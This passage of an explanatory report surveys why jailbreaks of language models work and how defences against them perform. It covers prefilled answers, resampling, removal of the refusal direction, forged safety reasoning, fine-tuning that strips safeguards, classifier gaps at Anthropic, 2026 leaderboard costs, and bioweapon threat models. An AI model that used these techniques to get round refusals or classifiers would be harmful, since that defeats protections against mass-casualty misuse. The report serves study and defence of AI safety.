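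Resampling separates shallow alignment from the other explanations even more clearly. Qi and colleagues varied the settings that control how randomly a model picks its next token, and drew many answers to each request. This produced harmful answers to 54.9% of the 330 requests, and to 84.3% of a different set. The requests were unchanged, so the attack added no strange format or competing instruction. Repeated attempts would get past any imperfect defence some of the time, which accounts for some of this result, but a model whose safety training reached further into the answer would have more chances to recover from an unlucky start.

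Qi and colleagues also tested that by fine-tuning the model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer switches to a refusal partway through.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Five tokens of the answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Resampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Nonsense suffix found by automated search | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The suffix attack's success rate fell less steeply than those of the other attacks. The attack searches for a string that makes an agreeable opening likely, so if shallow alignment were the whole explanation, one might expect an equally steep fall. Perhaps the search found better strings for the retrained model, or perhaps the suffixes also work in some other way, which would fit the finding in *Revisiting JBShield* that such strings lie far from normal inputs.

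Fine-tuning attacks, which retrain a model on harmful examples, also fit this account. After six training steps on 100 of these examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions had changed most over the first few tokens. In a separate experiment, a penalty that mainly discouraged changes to the first five tokens held the final rate to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it.

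Someone could argue that shallow alignment is just a form of unfamiliarity. That seems right to me as far as it goes, but the unfamiliar part is the answer rather than the request. Qi and colleagues explain shallow alignment by gaps in the training examples. People who write refusals don't normally write half a harmful answer first, and a model that always opens with a refusal during reinforcement learning is hardly ever penalised for what it would have written otherwise.

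 Adding refusals in Zulu or in computer code would do nothing to teach a model to stop halfway through a harmful answer in English.

A model may well have the information it would need to stop partway through a harmful answer. At various points in an answer, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the model's turn and read the model's internal state there. The further the model was into a harmful answer, the easier it was to distinguish this state from the state during a harmless answer. The answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal.

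### One refusal direction, or many mechanisms

Other researchers have looked inside models for whatever it is that jailbreaks switch off. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, located it by subtracting one average from another. In the version that *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses, the calculation is

r = (average of h over refused prompts) − (average of h over answered prompts),

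where h is the list of numbers that represents a prompt at one layer of the model. The result, r, is the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues removed the component along this direction from the internal states of several chat models, which had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. That effectively disabled their refusals. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

If refusal depends on one direction, every successful jailbreak must weaken the signal along it, whatever the prompt looks like. Ball and colleagues derived a correction from one class of jailbreaks and found that it also worked against very different classes, which fits this prediction.

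*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two 2025 papers that complicate the earlier account. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and found that a model could still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppressed its refusal.

Zhao and colleagues' result suggests a good way to distinguish two of the explanations. If an input works because it is unfamiliar, the simplest expectation is a weak harmfulness signal. If it works through competing objectives, the harmfulness signal should be strong and the refusal signal weak.

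*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, but steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing, apparently because the kinds share a core and differ mainly in style. A single direction is therefore a useful approximation for controlling refusals, but it doesn't fully describe them.

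Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, asked whether the attacks have a common mechanism. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and report 10,800 attempts, although 35 × 300 is 10,500. For each of five small open models, they trained probes (simple classifiers) to predict whether an attack would succeed, using the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything.

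The probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two when tested only on attack methods they had seen in training. Guessing would have scored 50%. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. On the omitted method, the probes' average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many did worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral 8B, which Kirch and colleagues describe as having no safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of prompts.

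The probes may have scored well partly by identifying the jailbreak method, since some methods succeeded far more often than others. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median success rate was 4% and the best was 40%. A probe that only identified the method would be useless on a new one. But the probes must have picked up something more, because using them to guide changes to the models' internal states nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers.

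Kirch's and Arditi's results could both be correct. Attacks could affect how a model processes the prompt in different ways and still all weaken the same refusal signal. A developer might then be able to defend against many attacks at once by strengthening that signal, but a detector trained on known attacks would still miss new ones.

### Attacks that carry over between models

A jailbreak written for one model often works on another. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tried to predict when this happens. They applied 33 attack strategies to 313 harmful requests and gave the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models, collecting ten answers per prompt from each model. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. They defined an attack's strength on a model as the average of its ten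 scores, and counted the attack as successful if its best score was at least 0.5.

They measured how similar two models were using only harmless prompts, so that refusals could not affect the result. For each model, they paired each of 10,000 prompts with the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. The similarity score was the number of pairs found in both models, divided by the number found in either.

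The more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair had poor transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had good transfer. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Similar models often come from the same developer and probably share safety data, so correlation alone would be weak evidence that similarity helps attacks transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts, adding some of the imitator's own refusals to preserve its safety training. The two models became more similar, and attacks built against the imitator worked better on the original. The training included none of the original's answers to harmful requests, so the imitator can't have directly copied gaps in the original's refusals.

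They conclude that jailbreaks result from a deeper flaw in how models represent text, and "not merely" from a failure of safety training to generalise. "Not merely" is about as strong a claim as the evidence allows, because how far a refusal generalises depends on which inputs a model represents as similar to its training examples. Two models that organise text in the same way, and both learned to refuse mostly in plain English, will probably fail to refuse on similar inputs. Shared representations would then explain where safety training fails to generalise, but would not replace that failure as an explanation of jailbreaks.

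The two accounts still make different predictions. If only gaps in safety data mattered, attacks should transfer between models with similar safety data. If representations matter too, attacks should also transfer between models that treat harmless text similarly, even when their safety data differ.

### A small model with known training data

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) invented a language and trained a tiny model (about three million parameters) on it, so that they would not have to guess about safety data.

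Each input in this language combines two task symbols with some text. Whether the input is unsafe depends on the combination, just as designing a bomb is dangerous but designing a bicycle or describing the history of bombs is not. Safety training taught the model to answer unsafe inputs with a null symbol that represents a refusal.

To create mismatched generalisation, the researchers left two of the twelve task symbols out of safety training but included an exact synonym of each. They created competing objectives by pairing a safe task with an unsafe one and by mixing safe and unsafe material in the text. The table shows how accurately the model carried out the instruction it should have refused, after each of three kinds of safety training.

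| Input | Supervised examples | Preference training | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain unsafe input | 51.6% | 11.8% | 5.0% |
| Competing objectives, mixed tasks | 88.1% | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| Competing objectives, mixed text | 100% | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| Mismatched generalisation | 100% | 96.1% | 98.5% |

Unlearning here means training the model not to give the harmful answer, as well as training it to refuse. The plain unsafe inputs are the baseline for each column.

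The last row is the clearest evidence that unfamiliarity alone can cause a jailbreak. The held-out symbol meant the same as its synonym and the model could carry it out, so the only relevant difference was that it wasn't in safety training.

The results for competing objectives are harder to interpret. The two versions had very different success rates, so the label alone is of little use in predicting how strong an attack will be. Although the setting was built to separate the two explanations, the mixed inputs were also unfamiliar to the model, because the safety examples were either wholly safe or wholly unsafe.

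Jain and colleagues then looked at the model's internal states. For each input they calculated

τ = (distance from the average unsafe state) − (distance from the average safe state),

which is positive when the input looks more like a safe one. Safety training pushed safe and unsafe inputs apart. Successful attacks of both kinds moved back towards the safe inputs, and stronger attacks moved further. The changes that safety training had made to the model's weights acted strongly on plain unsafe inputs but hardly at all on these attacks. So a weak refusal signal inside a model doesn't identify the cause, since both kinds of attack can produce it.

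A three-million-parameter model that refuses with a single symbol is much simpler than a commercial chatbot. Jain and colleagues found similar separation between safe and unsafe prompts in Llama 2 and Llama 3. But they could not isolate the effect of safety training in Llama 2, because Meta had not released a version with instruction tuning and no safety training. The toy model also doesn't show the pattern Zhao and colleagues reported, in which a model represents a request as harmful but answers it anyway.

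### Which explanation fits which attack

Mismatched generalisation best explains attacks that use encodings or code formats, and the rare-language attacks of 2023. Competing objectives best explains attacks that use role play, research framing or rules about the form of the answer. These are written in ordinary language and can work even better on weaker models. Shallow alignment best explains attacks in which the attacker supplies the start of the answer or keeps resampling. It may also explain why the Base64 attack worked much better when the answer was encoded too, since the stock opening of a refusal is in plain English.

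The refusal direction describes what many successful attacks do inside a model, whatever made them possible, while shared representations explain why an attack on one model also works on another. This includes nonsense suffixes optimised on the first model.

Past-tense requests are still hard to attribute to one explanation, because the o1 models sometimes answered even when summaries of their reasoning mentioned the possible harm. Measuring harmfulness and refusal separately on these prompts would be a more direct test than reading the summaries. Long conversations are even harder to attribute, because every explanation could apply. The safety data may not include the gradual approach, the instruction to stay helpful may outweigh the refusal, and a series of cooperative replies may work much like the opening words of a reply supplied by the attacker.

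## Defences against unfamiliar inputs and how well they hold

Developers can't collect training examples of an input nobody has thought of, but they can train on a wider range of inputs, teach a model to work out what a strange request means, check the answer as well as the request, and fix gaps soon after someone finds them. Anthropic and OpenAI combine several of these defences, and their models are now much harder to jailbreak than the ones Wei and colleagues broke in 2023. Some other developers' flagship models are still easy to jailbreak.

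### More and stranger training examples

Adversarial training adds known attacks to the safety data, each paired with a refusal. It can fully fix a weakness, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion found with requests reworded in the past tense, but it often protects only against the particular attack used in training. For FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) adapted most of the public jailbreaks they collected instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have patched the exact prompts but not the underlying techniques.

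The jailbreaks break down into 67 building blocks, such as personas, false claims of authority and encodings, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. No developer could write training examples for every combination by hand, but software like FAR.AI's could generate them by the million. Training on those examples should help against new combinations of the known techniques, but would probably help less against a technique that isn't among the 67.

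Protection in one subject may not extend to others. Using attacks an expert put together, Timm and colleagues found ten jailbreaks that worked on most biological requests to Grok 4.3, but none that did so on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects they tested, Grok 4.5 had about as many such jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A new biology filter or new training could explain this equally well.

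### Reasoning about a written policy

Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, taught a model safety rules directly instead of leaving it to infer them from examples, as ordinary safety training does. They gave a model requests along with the relevant parts of OpenAI's safety policy, and had it write out its reasoning before answering. A second model, which also had the policy, graded the results. They fine-tuned on the best ones with the policy text removed from the prompt, so that the model had to learn to recall the policy. They then used reinforcement learning, again with a grader that had the policy.

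Reasoning before answering should help with unfamiliar inputs because the model can decode a message into a familiar form before deciding what to do. If the restaurant's chatbot first writes that a Welsh message asks for the sauce recipe, its English training applies. To test this, Guan and colleagues trained one version of their model on safety examples in plain English only. That version handled harmful requests in other languages and in encodings about as well as a version whose training had included them.

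Other researchers' results fit this only partly. OpenAI used the method on its o1 models, which resisted the code attack almost completely, but past-tense requests and long conversations still succeeded against them more than half the time. Reasoning seems to help most when a request is hard to decipher, and less when the model can read the request easily but has to judge whether the policy covers it.

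An attacker who can write part of a model's output can forge the model's reasoning. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) started DeepSeek-V4-Pro's response with a fake safety assessment that approved the request. The model then gave harmful help 99.6% of the time.

### Checking the answer

Safety classifiers can avoid the problem of strange requests by checking the chatbot's replies. An attacker can disguise a request in many ways but usually wants an answer in plain language. A filter that looks for the sauce recipe in those replies doesn't need to handle Welsh, or to have been trained on whatever trick the customer used.

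Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution. A language model uses the list to write many example requests and answers, which the researchers vary by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They train one classifier on inputs and another on outputs. To cover a new subject, they edit the list and generate new examples, which is much quicker than collecting them.

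The output classifier reassesses the answer as each token arrives. This makes up for shallow alignment, since the classifier can still stop an answer partway through if the model failed to refuse at the start.

In more than 3,000 hours of attacks on an early version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, nobody found a single method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But that version refused too many harmless requests to be usable. A more practical version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% on the unprotected model to 4.4%, and required 23.7% more computation. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a version online in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels of the challenge within a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

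Output screening works less well when the attacker disguises the answer too, for example by having the model reply in Base64. Attackers can also ask for the answer in harmless-looking pieces, or with innocent words in place of revealing ones. A person or classifier that sees such an answer without the question may find nothing wrong with it. A classifier also can't easily judge an answer whose harm depends entirely on how the reader intends to use it.

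Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore had the classifier read each answer together with the conversation that led to it. This takes more computation, so a lightweight first stage checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more. The system also uses probes that read the model's internal state. It needs about a fortieth of the computation required to run the full-conversation classifier on everything, and 1,700 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak.

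Internal probes come close to the parity that Wei and colleagues called for, because a model that writes a disguised answer still has to represent what it is writing. Kirch and colleagues found that their probes often failed on unfamiliar attack methods, but those probes predicted from the prompt alone whether an attack would succeed. Anthropic's probes look for harmful content in the exchange, and that content may vary less between attacks.

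Timm and colleagues also recommend monitoring the model's private reasoning. An attacker can order a model to encode its answer, but the developer doesn't have to train the model to follow such orders in reasoning that the user never sees.

### Bounties and repairs

A bug bounty pays outsiders to find attacks that the developer didn't foresee. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes one that gives approved hackers eight biological questions that Anthropic's classifiers should block. The company pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and less for a method that works on only some of the questions. On average, more than 100 hackers had been active each month since May 2025.

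Anthropic found that many of the jailbreaks exploited overlapping weaknesses, so a fix for one may also block others that nobody has reported. Anthropic can also train on the hackers' attempts.

In the same document, Anthropic wrote that it was not aware of any publicly known universal jailbreak of its upgraded classifiers since their launch in May 2025. This was better than its earlier forecast that such jailbreaks would be available on as many as one day in every five to ten. However, it counted a jailbreak as publicly known only if an ordinary internet search would readily find it. Firms it paid to search private forums and black markets also found none, though Anthropic acknowledged that they may not have got into the right places.

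Anthropic learned of jailbreaks privately, through the bounty and from outside testers. It had fixed all but the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped. The speed of repair matters because a bounty only shortens the time for which unforeseen attacks work.

The classifiers also protect a model only where they are running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that from May 2025 to April 2026 its blocking classifiers had not covered the platforms on which contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated kind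 of attacker that Anthropic worries about.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from authorised attack exercises. Staff read the other 62 and found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse. The search covered only harmful biological content and relied on a model to find it, so it can't rule out misuse, but the results make frequent misuse unlikely.

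The same platforms had a second gap. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. For about two weeks, they could use models including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, with no biological classifiers blocking its answers.

The February document did not consider these platforms. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low", and it now thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely. Its earlier statement about public jailbreaks may still be accurate, but nobody needed a jailbreak on a platform with no classifiers. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had expected mistakes at least as bad, and had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. Other developers may well have similar gaps that they haven't found or disclosed.

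Some gaps in these defences are deliberate. In February, Anthropic exempted certain vetted customers from the biology classifiers, including a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions and a few hundred other users. It also offered a version without required classifiers to US government users with security clearances. Researchers need such exemptions to do legitimate work, but each one adds another account worth stealing.

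### What the 2026 tests measured

The broadest public comparison of hosted models is the leaderboard that Timm and colleagues produced for FAR.AI in July 2026. They built 1,000 attacks by combining their building blocks at random, and an experienced attacker put together another 500. None of the attacks changed in response to the model's replies. The team tested them on harmful requests in five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Each subject had 72 requests, but the team tried an attack on all 72 only if it had worked on at least half of two smaller samples. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in a subject.

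| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Against Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random combinations and 77% of the expert's were universal in at least one subject. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), slightly overstates this result by describing $58 as enough for an attack that extracted harmful information in every subject. The technical report counts attacks that were universal in at least one subject, and none of the expert's attacks was universal in biology.

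The zeros are good evidence of strong defences, but they don't show that no universal jailbreak exists. Suppose one in a thousand of the possible combinations worked on Fable 5. A random sample of 1,000 would miss them all 37% of the time, and the full set of 100 million would contain 100,000 working jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failures make a rate that high less likely, but those attempts used the same building blocks. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools. It would rise if the team ran more unsuccessful attacks, even if the model stayed the same.

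In a sample checked by people, the automated grader also missed 23.6% of the real successes overall and 33% of those in biology. If it missed 33% of the successes for every biological jailbreak, even one that always worked would score only about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The miss rate can't have been the same for all of them, because ten biological jailbreaks passed 75% on Grok 4.3, but the misses still make the absence of universal biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 weaker evidence that it resists them. The grader's errors probably don't explain the very large gap between the top two models and the bottom two.

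Other evidence shows that the two strongest models can be jailbroken in a looser sense. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, by the security writer Schneier (2026), discussed a jailbreak of Fable 5 in June, the month of its release. In *For Research Purpose Only*, an attack on GPT-5.6 Sol worked on just over a third of requests. It would not count as universal on the leaderboard, but it would give an attacker plenty of harmful answers.

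The company Gray Swan measures something closer to that. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt, using methods drawn from public competitions, breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026 the rates for biological requests were 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. The rates for chemical requests were 1.4%, 2.3% and 5.7% respectively. In that month's competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once.

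If each attempt had a 2.9% chance of success, 25 independent attempts would have a 52% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. But a project that needed answers to 40 different questions would take about 1,400 attempts on average, and each failure would give the developer a chance to notice. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker would need little more than one attempt per question. Some attempts can therefore succeed even on a model with no known universal jailbreak.

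The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI found one for every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. But between two models released six months apart, the time needed for a jailbreak on biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. Experts differ in skill, and some have help that an attacker wouldn't have. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores so that they could refine their attacks.

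| Test | What it measures | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | Number and cost of universal jailbreaks | Fixed combinations of known tricks |
| Gray Swan | Chance of a break within one attempt | Attacks drawn from public competitions |
| AISI | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak | Experts searching for a weakness |
| Struppek and colleagues | Share of harmful requests answered | Three prepared attacks on one model |

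These figures have different units and can't be converted into one another. The tests also use different requests and graders, and models from different months. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.9% rate on Gray Swan's tracker doesn't mean it is weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no universal jailbreaks on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Comparisons within a single test are much more reliable.

### Models that anyone can download

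Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can run a copy. Whoever runs the copy can do so without a classifier, write the start of the model's answers, retrain it or remove its refusal direction. Jailbreaks are then only one of several ways to get around the model's safety training.

Struppek and colleagues tested one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in May 2026. It refused every direct request for help with terrorism, cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Three attacks then succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every subject, and each took an attacker between 15 minutes and two and a half hours. The quickest used a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model without any changes.

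All three attacks went through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have blocked them with classifiers. So the result reflects missing defences as well as the openness of the weights. DeepSeek can improve its own service, but it can't fix copies that other people have downloaded.

Retraining is cheap too. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, removed the safeguards from Llama models by fine-tuning them on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They estimated what this made available as

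effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance,

where accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology that the model gets right, and compliance is its rate of answering dangerous requests.

Suppose a small model has 40% accuracy and a large one 80%, and fine-tuning raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both. The measure, accuracy multiplied by compliance, rises from 2% to 38% for the small model and from 4% to 76% for the large one. Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing safeguards from Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters likewise raised the measure more in models that knew more. Multiple-choice questions test only knowledge, so the measure doesn't show how much the models would help someone in practice.

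A developer can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that a jailbreak has less to extract. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, before its planned release as an open model. To do this, the company removed cyber-related data from training while keeping general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

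Removing dangerous knowledge from a model doesn't depend on recognising a strange input, and a high compliance rate doesn't show that this defence failed. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with almost every request under FAR.AI's strongest attack, but a model that complies may still be bad at hacking. However, users may be able to put the knowledge back. Anthropic removes some dangerous data from its own models' training, and wrote in February that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo the removal by fine-tuning.

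AISI regards openly releasing the weights of a dangerously capable model as a persistent and irreversible risk. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI's finding that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap between open and closed models was six to ten months for most of 2025. Good safeguards on the best closed models therefore delay wide access to a given level of hacking ability, perhaps by only a few months.

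### A permanent weakness or a matter of cost

The weakness of hosted models now seems to depend on how much time and money an attacker can spend, rather than being permanent. The time experts needed rose about fortyfold in six months, and on the leaderboard the cost of finding a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold among models tested in the same month. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, using methods that other developers could copy.

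In February, Anthropic wrote that well-known universal jailbreaks could still get around the refusals of most models that lacked classifiers like its own. Added defences such as these classifiers make gaps in safety training harder to exploit, but don't necessarily close them.

Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, developed an automated search that found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's classifiers using only whether each attempt was blocked. FAR.AI left adaptive methods like this out of its July test because of their cost, so the leaderboard provides little evidence of how the top two models would fare against them.

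The automated search triggers a great many blocks before it succeeds, so a developer could catch it by looking for patterns across an account's requests. In May 2025, Anthropic planned to run more powerful classifiers over past conversations to find jailbreaks. By February 2026 it had made this a lower priority because the results had not been useful enough to act on. That choice was reasonable against people trying jailbreaks by hand but looks riskier against an automated search.

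A determined attacker also doesn't have to break the strongest model. If Grok 4.5 can do the job, the attacker only has to spend $58, however much Fable 5 would cost. Better defences at Anthropic and OpenAI protect against misuse of capabilities that only their models have, until a less protected model catches up. With open weights, developers can't fix the weakness in copies they have already released and can only change the next release.

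## The threat models behind refusals

An attacker can jailbreak Grok 4.5 for $58, but how much this matters depends on what the attacker still has to do afterwards. Someone who wants a convincing scam email is nearly finished, while someone who wants a biological weapon still has months of difficult work ahead. Developers design their strictest refusals around threat models that try to account for this difference. Some of these threat models are public, so outsiders can check whether they really overlook the skills and materials an attacker needs.

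### The parts of a threat model

The restaurant's threat model had an actor (the rival cook), an aim, a series of steps, existing obstacles and a change due to AI. A complete threat model also needs the scale of the harm and its likelihood. For example, the restaurant might lose a tenth of its customers, and perhaps one cook in town is dishonest enough to try.

The rest of a threat model depends on which actor it assumes, and a single figure for uplift means little without a description of who was helped. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but still lack expertise and struggle with the physical work. Organised groups can pool their skills and turn the same information into action. Insiders may be able to avoid a model's safeguards altogether. States gain less in relative terms because they are already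 so capable, but a modest gain for a state could matter more than a large one for a lone actor.

### A formula for added harm

The simplest way to combine these parts is

added harm per year = N × (P₁ − P₀) × D,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P₀ is the chance that an attempt succeeds without AI, P₁ is the chance with AI, and D is the damage from one success.

A small increase in the chance that a catastrophic attack succeeds can add more expected harm than a larger increase in the success rate of a common crime. Suppose scammers make 100,000 attempts a year, a chatbot raises their chance of success by one percentage point, and each success costs the victim $2,000. The chatbot adds $2 million of harm a year. Now suppose someone attempts a catastrophic attack once every ten years, the chatbot raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, and a success does $10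 trillion of damage. The expected added harm is 0.1 × 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $1 billion a year.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a fuller version of this formula to compare developers' safety policies. They include all three quantities because AI might also lead more people to try or make each success more damaging. They multiply the quantities together with AI and again without it, then take the difference. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly starts with attackers who use little or no AI, then uses experts' estimates of how much AI would change each number.

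An attack with several steps succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

where each p is the chance of completing a step given that the earlier ones worked. Suppose the rival cook has a 50% chance of getting the recipe, a 90% chance of buying the ingredients, a 10% chance of cooking the sauce well enough and a 50% chance of finding customers. The overall chance is 2.25%. A chatbot that always gives away the recipe doubles it to 4.5%. But if the rival is such a bad cook that the chance of getting the sauce right is 0.1%, the same leak raises the overall chance only from 0.0225% to 0.045%. An obstacle that AI can't move shrinks the benefit of everything else AI provides. By the same arithmetic, a chatbot that kept the recipe secret but coached the rival's cooking from 10% to 40% would raise the overall chance to 9%, which is more than the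 leak achieves.

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, and information is the main barrier at only one. Large gains in information may therefore hardly change the overall chance of success, as the critics argue. But Anterola and colleagues caution against relying on this, because an attacker has several possible routes at some stages, and two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance that at least one works. They also treat the protection from physical and practical barriers as temporary, because AI and laboratory automation may be lowering those barriers.

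They do not calculate a figure for biological harm. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody has observed how often they are attempted, how likely they are to succeed or how much damage they do. Experts can estimate all three, but nobody can check those estimates against actual outcomes.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models the case of a lone attacker or very small group that starts an epidemic. Righetti assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a STEM bachelor's degree to make a virus in a laboratory, and that it also helps attackers plan. In his model, this raises the number of people who could carry out the technical work from about 89,000 to 981,000. Less skilled people also become twice as likely to try, although the chance that any one of them tries in a given year stays far below one in a million. AI does not change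 the modeled chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, which he puts at about 20%.

| Estimate per year | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths, Righetti | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Expected deaths, median of 11 reviewers | 2,000 | 8,000 |

Righetti's 90% range for expected deaths runs from 146 to 35,000 without AI help and from 1,200 to 305,000 with it. The difference of 12,000 deaths a year also depends on a level of AI ability that he assumed rather than measured. Even so, the example shows how a developer could accept that almost nobody will ever attempt such an attack and still consider the risk serious.

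Refusals affect this calculation by limiting who can use the model's abilities. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access over the internet, lower when only vetted users have access, and possibly higher when anyone can download the model's weights. Refusals should reduce exposure if they are expensive to get around, so ones that cost $58 to get around probably reduce it very little.

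### Anthropic's model for known weapons

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has separate threat models for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. The threat model for known weapons covers individuals or small groups with fairly modest resources who want to commit mass murder. Anthropic thinks a sufficiently capable AI model could raise novices among them to the level of experts by easing bottlenecks in skill and automation as well as knowledge.

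Anthropic does not put a probability on such an attack. It acknowledges that terrorists have rarely used these weapons and have caused limited casualties when they did. But it argues that even a modest increase in the risk deserves high priority because of the potential scale of the harm. It notes that COVID-19 caused trillions of dollars in economic losses, that defences against a pandemic are hard to build, and that an attack might come without warning.

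Anthropic gives biological weapons with pandemic potential the highest priority. Chemical attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to do comparable damage, giving the authorities chances to catch them. The report does not focus on nuclear and radiological weapons, because getting the materials is a bigger obstacle than knowing how to make the weapons. (Anthropic is working on nuclear risks separately with the US Department of Energy.) Critics apply the same reasoning to biological weapons, but Anthropic thinks biology is different.

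In its threat model, Anthropic expects a project to take months and a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak that works only once, or makes the model's answers vague or wrong, would be of little use to them. Anthropic therefore gives priority to jailbreaks that are universal, meaning they work on most questions in the domain, and that keep the model's ability intact. It had already singled out attacks of this kind in May 2025. Its limited testing suggests that many jailbreaks make the model's answers worse, often much worse.

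A weakness of this reasoning is that some attackers may need only one answer. The commentator thezvi argues that a person who has overcome every obstacle but one could gain a great deal from a single conversation. Suppose the rival cook has a 90% chance of cooking the sauce well but only a 1% chance of getting the recipe, and the other odds are as before. One leaked recipe raises the overall chance from 0.4% to about 40%. Anthropic says it isn't sure whether short interactions could help a non-expert. Its classifiers are meant to block brief guidance too, but it is less confident in them if brief guidance is enough.

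Anthropic is also unsure how much its models would help over a long project. It doesn't know how skilled an attacker would be, it has to test models on safer stand-ins for the dangerous tasks, and experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters. Anthropic regards this question, which the critics consider decisive, as open, and it blocks requests in case tacit knowledge turns out to be a weaker barrier than the critics think.

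### The August 2026 update

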